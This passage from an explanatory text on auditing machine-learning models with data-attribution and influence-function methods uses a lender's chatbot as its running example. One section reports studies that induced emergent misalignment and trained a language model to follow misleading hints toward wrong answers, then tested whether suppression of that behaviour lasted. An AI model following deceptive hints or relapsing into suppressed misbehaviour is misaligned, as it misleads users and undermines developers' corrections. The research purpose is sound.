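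Results on fine-tuning are more mixed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes experiments in which filtering by influence raised or lowered emergent misalignment as predicted, but the most and least influential examples differed between models. Luo and colleagues used a ranking from a model with 1 billion parameters to choose which examples to rewrite for three other models. The rewriting still worked, sometimes better and sometimes worse than with each model's own ranking. A ranking from one model can be good enough to choose which data to edit for another, but it doesn't identify which examples caused the other model's answer.

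For a lender that retrains every year, a finding such as "letters from this branch teach the chatbot to promise refunds" is more likely to hold after retraining than "letter 4,817 teaches the chatbot to promise refunds". The auditor should still test it on the new model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the ones it needs now, so an old influence ranking may also be a poor guide to what the lender should train on next.

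Feature attributions also go out of date. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tracks the same failures across successive versions of OLMo 3 7B Think and finds that the importance of different parts of the prompt changed most during supervised fine-tuning.

### Later training can hide earlier data

A developer who finds a bad behaviour often trains the model further to suppress it. The data that caused the behaviour may then seem to have no influence, even though the model retains some of what it learned from that data.

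He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers. They measured how often a hint made the model switch from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one.

| Stage | Rate of following wrong hints |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% |
| After 2,000 training examples, most of them following wrong hints | 70.3% |
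| After fine-tuning on correct answers to questions with hints | 5.9% |
| After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% |

The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% is weak evidence that the old behaviour returned. The final rate is well below the original model's 26.1%, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, hardly changed (3.9% to 4.5%). *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) also found that harmless fine-tuning made models follow hints more, even models that had never been trained to resist them. Broad misalignment, which He and colleagues induced with insecure code, did not return after unrelated training. To distinguish a relapse from the general effect of fine-tuning on hint following, an auditor can give the original model the same unrelated training.

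Tracing through several stages is possible. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, introduced a way to trace a fine-tuned model's prediction back to its pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* extends it to the fine-tuning of all of a language model's parameters. The extension assumes that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters, and represents this as a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on moving away from them. Apart from sign and constant factors, the score is

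$$\nabla q(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla l_i(\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

The subscript "pt" marks the pretrained model and "ft" the fine-tuned one. The right-hand part, $H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla l_i$, describes how the example moved the pretrained parameters, and the inverse before it describes how much of that movement remains after fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning data have curvature $h$, the remaining share is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, half remains where $h=1$ and a tenth where $h=9$. If fine-tuning changed the parameters a lot, the assumption fails and the score may be wrong.

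Commercial tools may cover only one stage of training. Seekr, a platform for fine-tuning language models, offers a service that lists the question-and-answer pairs behind a model's response. According to its documentation, updated in November 2026, if a customer has fine-tuned a model several times, the list includes only pairs from the latest run. If a prompt matches only data from an earlier run, the list is empty. The service isn't available for models trained with preference or reinforcement fine-tuning.

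Suppose a lender fine-tunes its chatbot on old letters in January and on new product descriptions in June. An auditor who uses Seekr's tool in July to find out why the chatbot promises refunds may get an empty list, even if the chatbot learned to do so from the January letters. According to the documentation, an empty list can mean the model found no relevant training pairs. The auditor could easily mistake an empty list for evidence that no training data were responsible. If the January version is still available, the auditor can trace the same answer there to see which letters influenced that version, but must then check whether the influence remained after the June fine-tuning.

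### When a model affects its own later training data

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so its decisions shape its future training data. The effect of deleting an old record therefore depends on whether later data stay the same.

Suppose a lender estimates the default risk of self-employed applicants as the share of past self-employed borrowers who defaulted, and lends to them only if it is below 15%. The lender has ten such records, two of them defaults, so it estimates the risk at 20% and stops lending to this group. Without one of the default records, the estimate would be 1 in 9, or 11%. If later data stay fixed, that record raises the estimate by 9 percentage points.

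But at 11% the lender would have kept lending. If it had made 20 more loans and six had defaulted, the estimate would now be 7 in 29, or 24%. Compared with that outcome, the record lowers the estimated risk by 4 points.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that rerunning training on the logged data generally can't reveal the second effect. An exception is a system that influences later data only through choices made with known probabilities and gives every relevant option some chance of being chosen. A lender could meet these conditions by approving a few applicants at random, if the outcomes for a given kind of applicant don't otherwise depend on the model.

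Online reinforcement learning has the same feedback, because the model generates the answers it is then trained on. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small language model during such training and tried to trace it to the responsible steps. Ranking steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, found the responsible ones at more than four times the chance rate. On two of three seeds, this ranking matched or beat the best method that used such information. An auditor should therefore run the same ranking before trusting a trace through reinforcement learning.

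### Using influence to explain a shift

Influence functions can also help an auditor understand how two datasets differ. Here they trace the output of a second model, trained to tell the datasets apart, instead of the deployed model. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, look for the cases in one dataset that do most to make its important features differ from those in the other. Their method has three steps:

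1. Fit many decision trees to each dataset, keep those that are almost as accurate as the best, and average their SHAP values for each case.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell from these values which dataset a case came from.
3. Use influence functions to find the cases in the second dataset whose removal would make the logistic regression worst at telling the datasets apart.

This resembles the Explanation Shift Detector, which computes attributions from one frozen model. Babbar and colleagues instead fit separate trees to each dataset's labels, so their method can respond to a concept shift. Sign conventions also matter in the third step. Babbar and colleagues describe the chosen cases as the ones that most harm the logistic regression, but their formula selects those that help it most, as the method's purpose requires.

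They applied the method to credit reports, dividing applicants by an external risk score. Of the 5,312 people with a score of 70 or less, 67% had defaulted. Of the 4,559 with a higher score, 26% had. (Babbar and colleagues call the first group low-risk, which the default rates contradict.)

The method picked 50 people from the second group, of whom 44 had defaulted. Their credit records looked excellent, with longer histories than the rest of the group, almost no late payments and no recent credit enquiries. After Babbar and colleagues removed these 50 people, about 1% of the group, the importance of several features moved closer to their importance in the first group.

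A list like this is more useful to a lender than a drift statistic, because a credit officer can read the 50 files and look for a common cause, such as fraud or an employer that closed. But the two groups came from one dataset, not two periods, so the example doesn't show that the method can explain drift over time. An auditor should also remove 50 random cases for comparison. The list doesn't show which training loans caused the deployed model's errors. To find those loans, the auditor can run the deployed model on the 50 cases and trace its worst predictions back to the training data.

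### What an audit report should record

Another auditor can rerun a trace only if the report identifies everything the scores depend on.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier for the exact parameters; every earlier training stage; the optimiser, learning rates and batch sizes; which intermediate copies exist |
| Data window | The version of the training data, including deletions; the dates of the live data; the reference and background samples |
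| Query set | The exact cases or prompts; their labels and the date of those labels; whether the query is a prediction, a loss or a probe |
| Method | Software version; damping; the layers included; any filter that chose the candidates; the sign convention; the results of retraining checks |
| Seeds | Seeds for training, random projections and generated answers; the number of retrained models |
| Expiry condition | The changes that make the finding invalid, and a date for the next review |

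The list includes the optimiser and learning rates because Deng and colleagues found that they affect the size of the errors. Mlodozeniec and colleagues distinguish the effect on the average output from the effect on the variation between runs. If the auditor retrained with several seeds, the report should also state which of these effects the auditor measured.

When a finding expires should depend on what kind of finding it is. A score for one applicant's prediction expires when the model's parameters change. An average over a query set also expires when live cases no longer resemble that set, which the auditor can check with a drift test. A finding that a training example is harmful expires when the correct answers change enough to reverse the example's effect.

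The auditor can sometimes calculate that last threshold in advance. In the three-point regression, if the correct answer at $x=2$ is always either 2 or 4, the finding that (3,6) is harmful there no longer holds once about 32% of the answers are 4. A lender could calculate a similar threshold for the default rate among permanent workers. Since it may not learn that rate until years after granting the loans, the report also needs a fixed date by which someone must repeat the trace, even if no alarm has gone off.
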